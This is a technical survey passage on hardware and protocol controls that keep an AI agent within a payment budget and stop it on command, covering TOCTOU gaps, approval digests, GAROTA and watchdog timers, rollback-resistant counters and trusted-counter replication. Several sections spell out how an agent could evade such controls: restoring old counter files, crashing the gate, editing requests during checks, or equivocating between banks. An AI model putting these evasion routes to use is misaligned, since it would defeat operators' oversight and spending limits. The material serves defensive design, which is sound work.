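The defence that Jiang and colleagues built records every relevant change to the page during planning. It checks the record just before the agent acts, and if anything has changed, it cancels the action and alerts the user. On the one agent they tested, the flaw appeared in 100% of cases without the defence and 0% with it. A warning in the agent's prompt made no difference. The remaining gap was about 0.13 seconds, compared with roughly 10 seconds of planning, and the researchers argue that an attacker can't predict when it will occur. That is plausible for a page that changes once, but a page that changes constantly, as many do because of advertisements, would keep the agent from acting at all. The defence also monitors only the page, while the website's server sets the charge when the click arrives.

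*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) lists only these two papers under TOCTOU, out of 39 on the security of the software around AI agents. The count understates the related work, since the review puts each paper in only one of its 17 categories. Rashidi finds the same root cause, "authorization is checked once and trusted forever", in research on permissions that outlive their task and on tools whose descriptions change after approval. The review also cites a flaw in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, since patched, that could let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the project.

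### Checking a private copy

The limiter can close the gap in the opening example by copying the request into memory that only the gate can write.

```
copy = request                    (into the gate's private memory)
if copy breaks a rule: refuse and stop
raise the counter, or refuse and stop
send copy, and log copy
```

The agent may alter the request while the gate is copying it, so the copy could combine the old payee with a new amount. This does no harm, because the gate checks the copy and sends exactly what it checked. But if any later step reads the original again, it could use values the gate hasn't checked.

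Watson describes several attempts to give wrappers this property. One made the program's memory read-only during the call, which disrupted legitimate threads that kept other data on the same page. Another stored a copy of the arguments in the kernel, but the kernel then had to read from that copy too, and the extra copying was slow. Watson considers it cleaner to deliver all the arguments to the kernel in one message, or to do the check inside the kernel while it holds a lock on the object.

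Copying a request keeps its words from changing, but what they refer to can still change. If the request names "Acme" and the payment service looks up the account number in an address book that the agent can edit, the agent can still redirect the money. The gate should look up the account number itself, check it, and send the number, much as a careful UNIX program uses a file descriptor instead of a path. Both the copy and the lookup depend on the gate's memory being private, and only hardware can keep it private if the software is compromised.

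### Binding an approval to one action

Some payments may need a person's approval, which can take hours. If the system records only that request 57 was approved, the agent can edit the request afterwards. The approver should instead sign a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the account number, amount, currency, expiry time and a one-time number. The gate computes the digest of its private copy of the request and refuses the payment if the two digests differ.

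The one-time number prevents the agent from using one approval for two payments. The gate has to atomically mark it as used, or two copies of the gate could both accept it. The expiry time limits how stale an approval can get. Rashidi describes a system, PORTICO, that goes further by withdrawing an agent's permission as soon as the subtask it was for is complete. None of this helps if compromised software controls the approver's screen, because the software can display one payment and submit the digest of another.

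An approval may also depend on facts outside the request, such as a price. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could accept an action with a precondition and carry it out only if the precondition still holds. This would work like CAS, with the state of the page as the expected value, but browsers do not currently offer it.

### Reserving the budget before acting

The CAS loop already reserves a place in the budget for each payment by raising the counter before the payment is sent. If the payment were sent first, a crash between the two steps would leave it uncounted, and an agent that could cause such crashes at will would have no limit on its payments.

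Reservation can also cover the stop flag. If the flag is one bit of the same memory word as the counter, setting it changes the word, so any CAS that expects a clear flag fails and no new reservation can succeed. The gate may still send payments it has already reserved, so the operator's stop command should report success only once the gate has sent or cancelled all of them.

A crash between reservation and payment is harder to handle. Suppose the counter is at 99 and the gate records each request on disk.

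| When the gate crashes | Counter | Payment made? | Record after restart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the reservation | 99 | No | None |
| After the reservation, before sending | 100 | No | Pending |
| After sending, before recording the confirmation | 100 | Yes | Pending |
| After recording the confirmation | 100 | Yes | Complete |

When the gate restarts, it cannot distinguish the two middle cases. If it sends the payment again, it may pay twice for one place in the budget. If it lowers the counter to 99, it may allow a 101st payment. The only safe option on its own is to leave the counter at 100 and give up the place. If such crashes prevent *r* payments from going out, the agent gets 100 − *r* payments. An agent that can crash the gate could use up the whole budget without paying anyone, which matters if other agents share it.

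Many payment services accept an idempotency key, a unique number attached to a request, and process only one request per key. The gate can then resend a pending payment with the same key without risk of paying twice, provided that the service still has the key on record.

The counter also has to survive the crash. If it exists only in ordinary memory, a restart sets it to 0 and the agent gets another 100 payments. Before sending each payment, the gate must therefore save the new value in storage that the agent can't restore to an older state.

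### Transactions and what they cannot undo

A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. The gate can use one to raise the counter, mark the approval as used, and save the request as pending. A crash then cannot leave an approval marked as used without a matching reservation.

Transactions can also reverse an agent's work. Rashidi mentions a sandbox that wraps an agent's actions in reversible units and that, in its developers' own evaluation, rolled back successfully every time. The sandbox can restore files because it can keep the old versions, but it can't take back a payment. If the gate sends the 100th payment and then rolls back its transaction, the counter returns to 99 even though the money is gone, and the agent can make a 101st payment. The gate must therefore not undo the reservation once a payment may have been sent.

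Watson similarly doubted a proposal to inspect each system call after it ran and repair any violation, because some calls, such as opening a network connection or deleting a file, have complex side effects. A refund doesn't roll back a payment either, since it is a second payment that the original recipient may refuse to make.

The remedies so far protect only memory that the limiter's own machine controls. The price of a ticket, the balance of an account and the owner of an account number are stored on other organizations' computers. The gap can be shortened, but no instruction on the limiter's processor can check one of these values and act on it in a single step.

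The organization that holds the state can sometimes do the check instead. A buyer who wants shares at no more than $600 can send a stock exchange a limit order, and the exchange compares the price with the limit at the moment of the trade. Card networks let a merchant place a hold on a customer's funds and collect the money later, and the customer's bank keeps track of the hold. Similarly, a bank could refuse the 101st payment from the agent's account. That limit would hold even if the agent took over the limiter's machine, but the bank's systems would then be part of the trusted computing base.

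## Safety code that cannot be interrupted or skipped

The payment gate can check a private copy of a request and send exactly that copy, but only if the processor runs all of the gate's steps in order. An agent that controls the machine's software can suspend the gate between two steps, jump into the middle of its code, or never start it. On small microcontrollers, a circuit next to the processor can prevent all three. Researchers have built these circuits for chips with a single core, a few kilobytes of memory and no operating system, such as the Texas Instruments MSP430.

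### A circuit that watches the processor

The circuit reads a few of the processor's internal signals every clock cycle. One is the program counter, the address of the running instruction, which shows whether that instruction belongs to trusted or untrusted code. Others show which memory address the processor is accessing and whether it is writing there. Two more cover direct memory access (DMA), which lets devices read and write memory without going through the processor. The circuit also detects interrupts, which make the processor drop its current work and run another routine, and checks whether software has disabled them.

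If the trusted code occupies the hexadecimal addresses F000 to F7FF and an instruction at 4A10 tries to write to F123, the circuit resets the device before the write takes effect. It does so because the program counter is outside the trusted range and the write address is inside it. This check works without identifying the malware or the purpose of the write. The circuit runs no software, so it contains no code for malware to modify.

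### Proving what ran

Designers used such circuits for remote attestation before they used them to force an action. Karim Eldefrawy, Gene Tsudik and colleagues published SMART in 2012, and VRASED followed in 2019 with a formally verified design. Both are hybrids in which a small amount of hardware protects a secret key and the code that uses it, while software does the calculation. This avoids the cost of a separate security chip.

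*ACFA* (Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2023) describes VRASED, in which a device uses its key to compute a fingerprint of its memory and the verifier's challenge. The verifier compares the result with the one it expects. The hardware hides the key from untrusted software, makes the attestation code run from its first instruction to its last, and keeps the memory from changing during the measurement. Later designs, APEX and PURE, built on VRASED to prove that a device had run a particular function, installed an update or erased its memory.

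All of these are passive roots of trust, like the TPM, so malware that controls the device can discard a request. The verifier can infer from the silence that something is wrong, but can't do anything about it. *GAROTA* (Aliaj, De Oliveira Nunes and Tsudik, 2021) gives the example of an industrial control system in which an operator discovers a large-scale compromise and orders every device to erase itself. Each device has an intact root of trust, but the malware discards the order, and somebody has to reprogram the devices by hand. Similarly, a passive root could prove that the gate had run for each payment, but the operator's stop command would reach the gate only if the agent's software passed it on.

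Passive roots of trust are still more common than active ones. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) sorts roots of trust into those for measurement and storage, neither of which makes a device act. *CASU* (2022) distinguishes passive from active roots and describes an active one that blocks every change to a device's software except authorized updates.

### GAROTA

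GAROTA is an active root of trust for the same class of small chips. It is designed to ensure that a chosen event, the trigger, always starts the trusted code, even if an adversary controls all software and data that hardware does not protect, and possibly the DMA controllers. The trigger can be anything that causes an interrupt, such as a sensor signal, an expiring timer or a network message. The device's owner sets up the trigger and installs the trusted code before malware can get in, and the circuit protects both from then on.

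The circuit enforces six rules and resets the device if anything breaks one.

| Forbidden | Exception | Attack prevented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing to program memory | The trusted code may do so | Replacing the trusted code, or the table that links interrupts to routines |
| Writing to the trigger's settings | The trusted code may do so | Turning the trigger off |
| Disabling interrupts | The trusted code may do so | Blocking every trigger at once |
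| Entering the trusted code | At its first instruction | Skipping a check at the start |
| Leaving the trusted code | From its last instruction | Cutting the code short |
| An interrupt or DMA activity while the trusted code runs | None | Suspending the code or changing its data |

After a reset, the processor runs a short startup routine and then the trusted code, before any other software. The reset also turns off interrupts and DMA, so malware can't disturb this run. If malware interrupts the trusted code, the code starts again from the beginning.

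Aliaj and colleagues wrote the rules in linear temporal logic, which adds time to ordinary logic. The last rule in the table is:

G{(PC ∈ TCB) ∧ (irq ∨ dma_en) → reset}

G means "at every moment", and ∨ means "or". PC is the program counter, and TCB here means only the address range of the trusted code. The signal irq is on during an interrupt, and dma_en is on when DMA is active. So the device resets whenever there is an interrupt or DMA activity while the processor is running trusted code.

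### From the rules to the guarantee

The rules have to add up to two goals. The goal of guaranteed triggering is:

G{trigger → F(PC = TCB_min)}

F means "at some later moment", and TCB_min is the address of the trusted code's first instruction. Whenever the trigger occurs, the processor eventually starts the trusted code from the beginning. The formula sets no deadline, so a designer who needs the alarm within a millisecond has to establish that time limit separately.

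The other goal, re-triggering on failure, covers what happens once the code has started:

G{PC ∈ TCB → [(¬irq ∧ ¬dma_en ∧ PC ∈ TCB) W (PC = TCB_max ∨ F(PC = TCB_min))]}

The symbol ¬ means "not" and TCB_max is the last instruction. W means that the condition on its left holds until the one on its right becomes true, or forever if that never happens. The formula means that the trusted code runs undisturbed until it either finishes or is due to start again.

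The proof combines the rules with a model of how the processor behaves. According to the model, a trigger always starts the trusted code as long as untrusted software never changes the trigger's configuration and never disables interrupts. The argument for guaranteed triggering shows that both conditions hold:

1. To change the configuration, software would have to alter the interrupt table, the routine it points to, or the trigger's settings. The table and the routine are in program memory.
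2. Only the processor and DMA can write to memory. The first two rules in the table reset the device if untrusted code or DMA tries to write to program memory or the settings, so no such change takes effect.
3. The third rule resets the device if untrusted code disables interrupts, so that attempt fails too.

Re-triggering depends on the first rule, which prevents untrusted software from changing program memory. In the model, a reset always leads to the trusted code if no such change has ever occurred. The entry and exit rules keep the processor from starting in the middle of the code or leaving early without a reset. The sixth rule turns any interrupt or DMA activity into a reset. The code therefore either reaches its last instruction or begins again.

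This goal alone would allow the code to restart forever without finishing. Aliaj and colleagues argue separately, in prose, that this cannot happen because malware needs interrupts or DMA to disturb the code, and both are off after a reset.

A model checker went through every possible state of each part of the circuit to confirm that the part obeys its rule. A theorem prover then confirmed that the rules and the processor model together imply the goals. Checking the 484 lines of hardware code in pieces took 3.1 seconds on a desktop computer. The design was split up because checking it all at once could have produced too many states to examine. The proof assumes that the processor behaves as modelled.

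### A temperature alarm

The main example in *GAROTA* is a temperature sensor that must sound an alarm even if malware controls the rest of the chip. A circuit with a heat-sensitive resistor puts 5 volts on an input pin once the temperature passes a threshold.

1. The pin's voltage goes from low to high, which causes an interrupt.
2. The interrupt table sends the processor to a routine that calls the trusted code.
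3. The trusted code disables interrupts and switches on a buzzer.
4. It counts to 100 million and switches the buzzer off.
5. It enables interrupts again and returns to the ordinary program.

If malware tries beforehand to redirect the interrupt, disable it or overwrite the alarm code, the device resets. Once the buzzer is on, no other software can run. A DMA transfer during the alarm would reset the device, and the alarm would start over.

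The alarm starts over after a reset only because the code sounds the buzzer every time it runs. The interrupt occurs only when the voltage rises, so if the code waited for a new interrupt after a reset and the room was already hot, the alarm would stay silent. Sounding the buzzer on every run also causes a false alarm whenever the device restarts.

The sample code never sets the buzzer's port as an output. If the ordinary program does this instead, malware could set the port as an input and silence the alarm, even though the trusted code would still run as guaranteed.

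### Costs and exclusions

Aliaj and colleagues tested GAROTA on a reprogrammable chip that imitated an MSP430. GAROTA's circuit added 42 lookup tables, the chip's basic units of logic, to the processor's 1,813 (2.3%) and 33 registers to its 692 (4.8%). GAROTA also reserves 2 kilobytes of program memory for the trusted code. Software ran as fast as before because the circuit works in parallel with the processor. GAROTA needed less extra hardware than VRASED, partly because it reuses the chip's existing interrupt hardware.

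The guarantee excludes physical attacks, including deliberately induced hardware faults and side channels. It also excludes attackers who flood, jam or drop network traffic, which matters only if the trigger comes from the network. It doesn't cover bugs in the trusted code, which the developer has to find before installing it. Such bugs can do more harm here than in ordinary code, because if the trusted code gets stuck in a loop, no other software can interrupt it.

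A payment limiter could use incoming network messages as its trigger. In a prototype of this kind, the trusted code inspects each message and resets the device if it starts with the letter "r". The prototype omits authentication for simplicity, but a real limiter would need it, because otherwise anyone could stop the agent.

Malware could reset the limiter's counter between two payments if the counter were in ordinary data memory, which GAROTA protects only while the trusted code runs. Program memory is a better place for it, because only the trusted code can ever write there. The agent might also bypass the gate by using the network port directly. To prevent this, the gate could keep the payment service's password in the trusted code's memory, with an optional GAROTA rule that resets the device if other software tries to read that memory. The gate would also have to erase any copies of the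 password from data memory after each use.

### Authenticated watchdog timers

GAROTA requires a new chip, but Cider, the system presented in *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things* (Xu, Huber et al., 2019), uses existing boards and a timer. Cider is for companies that manage thousands of connected devices from a central server, the hub. In the paper's terms, the hub "dominates" a device if it can force the device, within a bounded time, to run any code the hub chooses.

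An ordinary watchdog timer resets a device unless software renews it regularly. This catches crashes, but malware can renew the timer forever by writing to the same register. An authenticated watchdog timer accepts a renewal only if the hub has signed it. The device's software asks the timer for a nonce, a random number used once, and sends it to the hub with evidence of which software the device started. If the hub accepts the evidence, it signs a ticket containing the nonce and the number of seconds to add. The software passes the ticket to the timer, which checks the signature and the nonce.

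Suppose the timer has 4 hours left when the software asks for a 24-hour ticket.

| What happens | Timer's response | Time left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hub's ticket arrives | Both checks pass, and the timer adds 24 hours | 28 hours |
| An attacker blocks the ticket | The timer keeps counting down | 4 hours |
| Malware forges a ticket | The signature check fails | 4 hours |
| Malware submits yesterday's ticket again | The signature is genuine, but the nonce check fails | 4 hours |

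In the last three cases, the device resets after 4 hours unless it receives a valid ticket first. Trusted code runs immediately after the reset and checks whether the hub still approves the installed software. If not, the trusted code fetches a replacement. Before it hands over control, it starts the timer and write-protects itself, which only another reset can undo.

The timer doesn't detect malware. The evidence sent to the hub identifies the software that the device loaded at startup, so malware that breaks in later can use the same credentials to request tickets, and the hub will keep renewing until somebody notices. The operator can then refuse to renew, and the timer makes that refusal take effect whether or not the malware cooperates.

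The operator's decision may take effect late, partly because the software can collect a ticket in advance that lets it start once more without contacting the hub. In the first row of the table, an agent with such a ticket could run for 28 hours after the decision, go through the reset and run for another 24. Xu and colleagues suggest making up for this with a shorter timer. With tickets every minute, standard benchmarks slowed by only 0.28% to 0.64% on average, depending on the board. But a shorter timer reduces both how long a rejected program can continue and how long an outage the device can survive. With a one-minute timer, the device resets whenever the network fails for a minute.

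Cider's timer was a separate board with a microcontroller that cost less than $3. It ran 200 lines of control code plus a cryptographic library. The device's own trusted software was much larger, about 23,000 lines, because it needed storage and network drivers to replace software over a network. The network code ran with no more privilege than ordinary software, so an attacker who broke into it would gain control only until the next reset. A patent, *Cryptographic hardware watchdog*, describes a similar timer inside a TPM, which would let that normally passive chip reset its host.

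*The Lazarus Effect* (Huber, Hristozov and colleagues, 2020) removes the need for a separate timer board by running the timer's logic inside TrustZone-M, a feature of newer Arm microcontrollers that divides the chip into a secure and a normal world. The secure world controls the chip's ordinary watchdog, which usually runs for a few minutes at most. Tickets may last for weeks, so the secure code renews the watchdog repeatedly until the ticket runs out. For a 10-minute ticket and a one-minute watchdog, it starts a counter at 10 and lowers it by one at each renewal.

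*SMARM+* (2026) points out that both worlds share one processor core and its interrupts. In Lazarus, the secure code has to run to keep the device going, so if malware found a way to delay that code, the watchdog would reset the device. The sharing would be a weakness if the secure code had to run to stop the device.

Huber and colleagues also addressed attacks that Cider had not. Malware could put the chip into a sleep mode that stops the watchdog's clock, or write to flash memory until it wears out. Lazarus routes both operations from the normal world through the secure world, blocks the dangerous sleep modes, and limits the number of writes.

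CIDER and Lazarus were both meant to recover a device whatever its software did. *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* (Al Atiiq and Gehrmann, 2024) revisits that guarantee, and its title implies that the guarantee had failed in some respect.

### Logs that malware cannot withhold

An attacker can take over a program without changing its code. If a flaw lets him overwrite a function's return address, he can make the processor jump past the gate's check to the payment. Attesting the code would not detect this. Control-flow attestation therefore logs the source and destination of every jump, so a verifier can reconstruct the program's path. In earlier designs, however, malware could keep the log from reaching the verifier.

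ACFA combines such a log with an active root of trust. Its hardware writes the log to memory that no software can change. The trusted code runs when a timer expires, the log fills up, the program finishes or the device restarts, and software can't disable these triggers. The trusted code uses VRASED to authenticate the program and the log, sends the report to the verifier and waits. The verifier can let the program continue or order a repair, which might be an update, a full erasure or a shutdown. In the prototype, the repair was a shutdown.

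The circuit added 275 lookup tables and 202 registers, about 18.7% more hardware than the plain processor. It didn't slow the program between reports, but the program has to stop for each one. Caulfield and colleagues tested it with the software for a syringe pump, using a log of half a kilobyte and a deliberately short timer of 50 milliseconds. One run required nine reports, or seven with a log twice as large.

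A record of jumps can miss an attack that changes only data. If malware raises the payment limit from 100 to 1,000, the 101st payment follows the same path through the gate as the 100th. The verifier would notice only if it itself counted the payments in the log. Caulfield and colleagues mention that earlier work addressed this by also logging the program's data inputs.

### When the network fails

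A device that needs regular permission from a remote server stops when it can't reach the server, so an attacker who can't break into the device might still stop it by blocking its connection. Xu and colleagues assume that nobody can block the network indefinitely, because network operators would notice and respond. They cite a finding by the security company Symantec that fewer than 1% of network-layer flooding attacks in the third quarter of 2015 lasted more than 24 hours. A device would keep running through most such attacks if its timer lasted a day, but not if it lasted five minutes.

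In its strict version, ACFA keeps the program paused until the verifier replies, however long that takes. Caulfield and colleagues defend this by asking why anyone would want to guarantee availability to a compromised application. But a missing reply doesn't show that the application is compromised. A drug pump may be working correctly when a router fails, and the patient still needs the drug. ACFA can also resume the program after a timeout, or let it run for a fixed period before trying again. Both options give malware more time to run if it can block the network.

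Cider offers a third option, a "safe mode" that runs limited software, which the trusted code protects from changes. In this mode, an elevator could keep carrying passengers with its network connection off, so attackers couldn't reach it remotely.

For the payment limiter, stopping is usually the right choice, because the agent can't pay anyone without the network and most payments can wait. A system that must keep acting can't rely on stopping. The temperature alarm avoids this problem because its sensor, trigger and buzzer are all on the same device, so it can sound without outside approval.

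### Larger processors

A circuit like GAROTA's is harder to build for processors that run full operating systems. ACFA's checks rely on physical memory addresses, but programs on such processors use virtual addresses, which the operating system maps to physical memory. Caulfield and colleagues warn that a compromised operating system could change this mapping to get around the checks, and they leave the solution to future work.

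GAROTA follows a single program counter, so on a multicore device, another core could change the trusted code's data while that code runs, just as a DMA transfer could. To prevent this, the circuit would have to monitor every core, and perhaps halt the other cores until the trusted code had finished.

A timer that resets the whole board avoids both problems, because it doesn't depend on what any core is doing. Xu and colleagues ran Cider on two boards with four-core processors. The reset must reach every part that Cider relies on. On one of the boards, a Raspberry Pi module, the storage chip's reset pin wasn't connected to the processor's reset, so the write protection stayed on after a restart. The researchers soldered a wire between the two resets.

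*TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) describes a newer root of trust on a multicore Arm chip. In its prototype, the system software calls the firmware to record or replay a checkpoint of the machine's state. Nothing forces the software to make this call, so the prototype is closer to the passive designs. It is unclear whether anyone has extended GAROTA's guarantee to a multicore processor.

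## Counters and switches that cannot be turned back

The payment limiter must save its counter where it will survive a restart, but an agent that controls the machine's software also controls the disk. Suppose the gate writes a signed file after every payment. The agent copies the file after payment 40 and lets the gate continue to payment 90. It then crashes the machine, restores the old copy and restarts the gate, which reads 40 and permits 60 more payments. The agent has then made 150 payments in total, and it can repeat the process to make more.

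This is a rollback attack. The old file's signature still verifies, because the gate wrote that file and nobody has altered it since. Encryption doesn't help either, since the agent can copy and restore a file it can't read. Neither technique can show that a newer file exists. *CRISP* (2024), which presents a storage system with rollback protection, points out that an attacker can also use rollback to restore someone's revoked access. In the limiter, the agent could bring back a rule file that still lists a payee the operator has removed.

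Enclaves have the same weakness. Chockler and Gotsman note that the hardware protects an enclave only while its program runs, and that once the power is off, an attacker can restore an older version of the stored state without detection. In *SGX enclaves*, a thread on Intel's forum, Sam5 asked whether SGX, Intel's enclave technology, could prevent this. An Intel employee answered that the processor does not do so directly and recommended counters in the Management Engine, a separate controller in Intel's chipsets.

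### Hardware that moves in one direction

Several kinds of hardware can hold a value that software can't simply put back.

| Mechanism | What software can do | What undoes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monotonic counter | Raise a number | Nothing, though some chips let software delete the whole counter |
| One-way latch | Set a bit | A reset or an authorized act, depending on the design |
| Fuse | Burn a bit permanently | Nothing |
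| Replay-protected storage | Write any value, if it has a secret key | Another write with the key |
| TPM extend | Mix a new measurement into a register | A restart of the machine |

Manufacturers often use fuses to block old firmware. Each security update burns one more fuse, and the chip refuses any firmware whose version number is lower than the number of burned fuses. A chip with 32 fuses for this purpose supports 32 such updates.

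Replay-protected storage is a small area of a flash chip that shares a secret key with trusted software. Each write must include the chip's current write count and an authentication code computed with the key. The chip then raises the count, so replaying a recorded write fails. For a read, the software sends a random number that the chip must include in its authenticated reply, so the software can detect an old reply. But anyone with the key can replace a stored value with a lower one, which a true monotonic counter would prevent.

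The TPM's extend operation protects a history. A TPM register starts at zero when the machine starts, and software can change it only by this rule:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

H is a cryptographic hash function, which computes a short fingerprint, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. A machine that loads firmware, an operating system and the gate goes through these values:

```
R0 = 0
R1 = H(R0 ‖ fingerprint of firmware)
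R2 = H(R1 ‖ fingerprint of operating system)
R3 = H(R2 ‖ fingerprint of gate)
```

If the agent has replaced the gate, the last step gives a different value, X. To hide the replacement, the agent would need a measurement *m* for which H(X ‖ *m*) = R3, and nobody knows a practical way to find one for a sound hash function. Loading the same programs in another order also gives a different result.

The register can also serve as a latch. A TPM can store a password and release it only while the register holds R3. Once the gate has read the password, it extends the register again, and no later program can get the password from the TPM until the next restart. Restarting resets the register to zero, so extend can't keep a count of the agent's payments across restarts.

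### Saving and restoring with a counter

The usual defence against rollback is to label each saved file with the value of a monotonic counter. Suppose the counter and the newest file's label are both 90. For the next payment, the gate raises the counter to 91, writes a file labelled 91 and then pays. After a restart, it accepts only a file whose label equals the counter, so it rejects an older file labelled 40.

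The difficulty is a crash between the two writes.

| Order of writes | Counter after the crash | Label of newest file | Result at restart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counter first | 91 | 90 | Looks like a rollback, so the gate refuses to start |
| File first | 90 | 91 | The gate could accept the file and raise the counter |

*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes how the counter-first problem can lead a program to flag an honest server as an attacker, because the program can't distinguish a crash from an attack.

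Writing the file first avoids this but allows a subtler attack. The agent crashes the gate just after it writes file 91, then restarts it from file 90. The gate handles a different request, uses up a person's one-time approval for that request, writes a second file 91, raises the counter and pays. After another crash, the agent supplies the first file 91, which has the right label and payment count but lists the approval as unused. The hardware can prevent this by storing a digest of the accepted file along with the counter value. *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) proposes recording such a digest for a whole database.

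If the gate only has to enforce the budget, it can omit the file and count payments with the hardware counter, still incrementing the counter before each payment.

*Rollbaccine* (2025) distinguishes rollback detection from rollback resistance. Under detection, a program never runs on old data but may be unable to continue. Under resistance, it also recovers. Detection alone therefore turns a rollback attack into a denial of service, which the payment limiter can tolerate but a drug pump might not.

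### Speed, wear and withdrawal

SGX's counters allowed at most 20 increments per second and wore out slightly with each one, according to *Trust Management as a Service* (2020). *SvTPM* (2019) gives the total number of counters as 256. At the maximum rate, the increments for a limiter that makes 100 payments would take five seconds in total, but a database that saves 1,000 changes per second would need a counter 50 times as fast.

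*Trust Management as a Service* avoids most counter increments. Its server checks at startup that the database version equals the counter, then raises the counter once before it accepts any request. The two match again only after the server saves a new version. If it crashes first, the check fails at the next startup.

*CRISP* rejects SGX counters as impractical and finds similar problems with TPM counters. It instead uses the replay-protected block in eMMC flash chips, which is faster and lasts much longer. Intel later withdrew the SGX counter service on Linux, so designs that relied on it needed a substitute.

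A hardware counter also ties a program to one machine, which is awkward when a data centre moves programs between servers. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) proposes moving the counter value with the rest of the program's state, and stopping the program if the destination doesn't load the value correctly.

*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) replaces the local counter with a group of enclaves on different machines. Whenever a program saves its state, the other enclaves store its new counter value. After a restart, the program requests the latest value from them. If the agent restores the limiter's file labelled 40, the other machines return 90 and the limiter rejects the file. An attacker can defeat the scheme only by resetting every participating machine. According to the conference slides for ROTE (Matetic, 2017), an update takes 1 to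 2 milliseconds on a fast local network, compared with at least 50 for an SGX counter. But the limiter can't save or restart safely unless enough of the other machines are reachable.

### Sticky bits and traitors

When several machines or processes share a safety mechanism, some of them may be compromised. Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may do anything, including give false information. Herlihy's hierarchy of atomic operations doesn't cover such participants.

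Malkhi, Merritt, Reiter and colleagues (2003) studied shared memory with Byzantine processes, using an object called a sticky bit. A sticky bit starts out empty, and the first process to write 0 or 1 fixes its value. Later writes have no effect. Each object also has an access control list that specifies which processes may perform each operation on it. A Byzantine process can write a wrong value where it has permission, but it can't write anywhere else or erase what another process wrote.

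Suppose four copies of the gate must agree on whether to stop all payments. With a single sticky bit, they all read the same answer, but a traitor might write "continue" first even though every honest copy proposed "stop". Strong consensus rules this out by requiring that at least one honest copy proposed the chosen value. A copy can be sure of that only if it sees the same value from *t* + 1 copies, where *t* is the largest possible number of traitors.

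Malkhi and colleagues showed that sticky bits with access control can build any shared object if there are at least (2*t* + 1)(*t* + 1) processes, where *t* is the number that may be Byzantine. *Tight Bounds for Shared Memory Systems Accessed by Byzantine Processes* (Alon, Merritt and colleagues, 2005) lowered this to 3*t* + 1, the minimum for strong consensus. For *t* = 2, that means 7 processes instead of 15. But at this minimum, the method needs a number of jointly writable sticky bits that grows exponentially with *t*. For *t* = 10, it needs 352,716 bits with 31 processes but only 11 with 121 processes.

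Alon and colleagues also cite a proof by Attie that strong consensus is impossible with objects that processes can reset to their initial state. A traitor could use the reset to erase a decision after some honest processes had read it.

### Binding each payment to a number

Machines connected by a network have no shared memory to hold a sticky bit, so a traitor can send different messages to different recipients, which is called equivocation. *TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of counterfeiting electronic money by telling two payees that the same bill is unspent. The AI agent could try something similar with two banks that don't communicate. If each bank enforced a limit of 100 payments, the agent would get 200.

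TrInc is a small device, called a trinket, with little more than counters and a secret key. To send a message, a machine gives the trinket the message's digest and a new counter value *c*′. If *c*′ is at least the current value *c*, the trinket signs a statement containing its own identity, the counter's identity, *c*, *c*′ and the digest, and sets the counter to *c*′. If *c*′ is greater than *c*, the statement assigns every number from *c* + 1 to *c*′ to that message, and the trinket will never sign another statement that assigns any of them.

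Each bank can then require such a statement from the limiter's trinket and counter, for a payment that names that bank and claims numbers no higher than 100, and reject any statement it has already accepted. Every accepted payment uses up at least one number between 1 and 100, and no two payments share a number, so the banks together accept at most 100 payments without needing to communicate with each other. The limit holds even if the agent controls all the software on the limiter's machine, but the agent could then ignore the rule file.

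The trinket also has to prevent the agent from deleting the counter and creating a new one at zero. It numbers its counters from a master counter that only goes up, so a new counter never has an old one's identity. It also keeps its most recent statements, perhaps ten, in case the power fails before the machine has written them to disk. When *c*′ equals *c*, a statement uses up no numbers and only gives the current count. A bank can rule out an old copy by supplying a nonce for the statement.

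Levin and colleagues show that this is close to the smallest device that could work. A device with fewer than *n* possible states would have to sign two of *n* messages in the same state, so when it signed the second, it would have no record of signing the first. A device that signs 100 payments therefore needs at least 7 bits of memory.

TrInc simplified the design in *Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007), which put a whole log in the trusted part of the machine. Software could add entries and delete the oldest but never replace one. Each entry carried a digest of everything before it, much like a TPM register after an extend. Levin and colleagues got the same guarantee by keeping the log in ordinary memory and only two counters in the trinket.

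### Why three machines can do the work of four

A bank might run its payment system on several machines, called replicas, so that it keeps working if attackers break into some of them. Researchers have known since 1982 that tolerating *f* compromised replicas takes at least 3*f* + 1 replicas in total. If replicas can only crash, 2*f* + 1 are enough. Chun and colleagues attribute the difference to equivocation, in which a compromised replica sends conflicting messages to different replicas.

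The reason is how groups of replicas overlap. Up to *f* replicas may never answer, so the system must act once the rest agree.

| | Ordinary replicas | Replicas with trusted counters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 3*f* + 1 | 2*f* + 1 |
| Number that must agree | 2*f* + 1 | *f* + 1 |
| Smallest overlap between two agreeing groups | *f* + 1 | 1 |
| For *f* = 1 | 4 replicas, 3 agree, overlap 2 | 3 replicas, 2 agree, overlap 1 |

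With enough ordinary replicas, any two groups large enough to approve a decision share at least one honest replica, which won't support two conflicting decisions. With only three ordinary replicas, one of them a traitor, the two groups may share only the traitor. Suppose the agent has made 99 payments. The traitor tells one honest replica that payment 100 goes to Acme and the other that it goes to Mallory. The traitor and each honest replica form a pair with the two votes needed for approval, so both payments go out.

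If every vote needs a trusted counter's signature, the traitor can bind its vote number 100 to only one of the two payments. It could vote for the other payment under number 101, but honest replicas accept a replica's votes only in unbroken sequence. The replica that received 101 would wait for 100, and then see the conflict. *DuoBFT* (2020) explains that one replica in the overlap is enough because it can't equivocate and can't hide a vote without leaving a gap.

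Chun and colleagues found that a file service on such a system was about 4% slower than on a conventional system with ordinary replicas and about 24% slower than on a single unprotected server.

Gupta and colleagues (2023) raised three objections to this use of trusted counters and proposed keeping 3*f* + 1 replicas and using the counters for speed instead. Bessani, Correia and colleagues (2023), several of whom had helped design the criticized systems, answered the objections in *Vivisecting the Dissection*.

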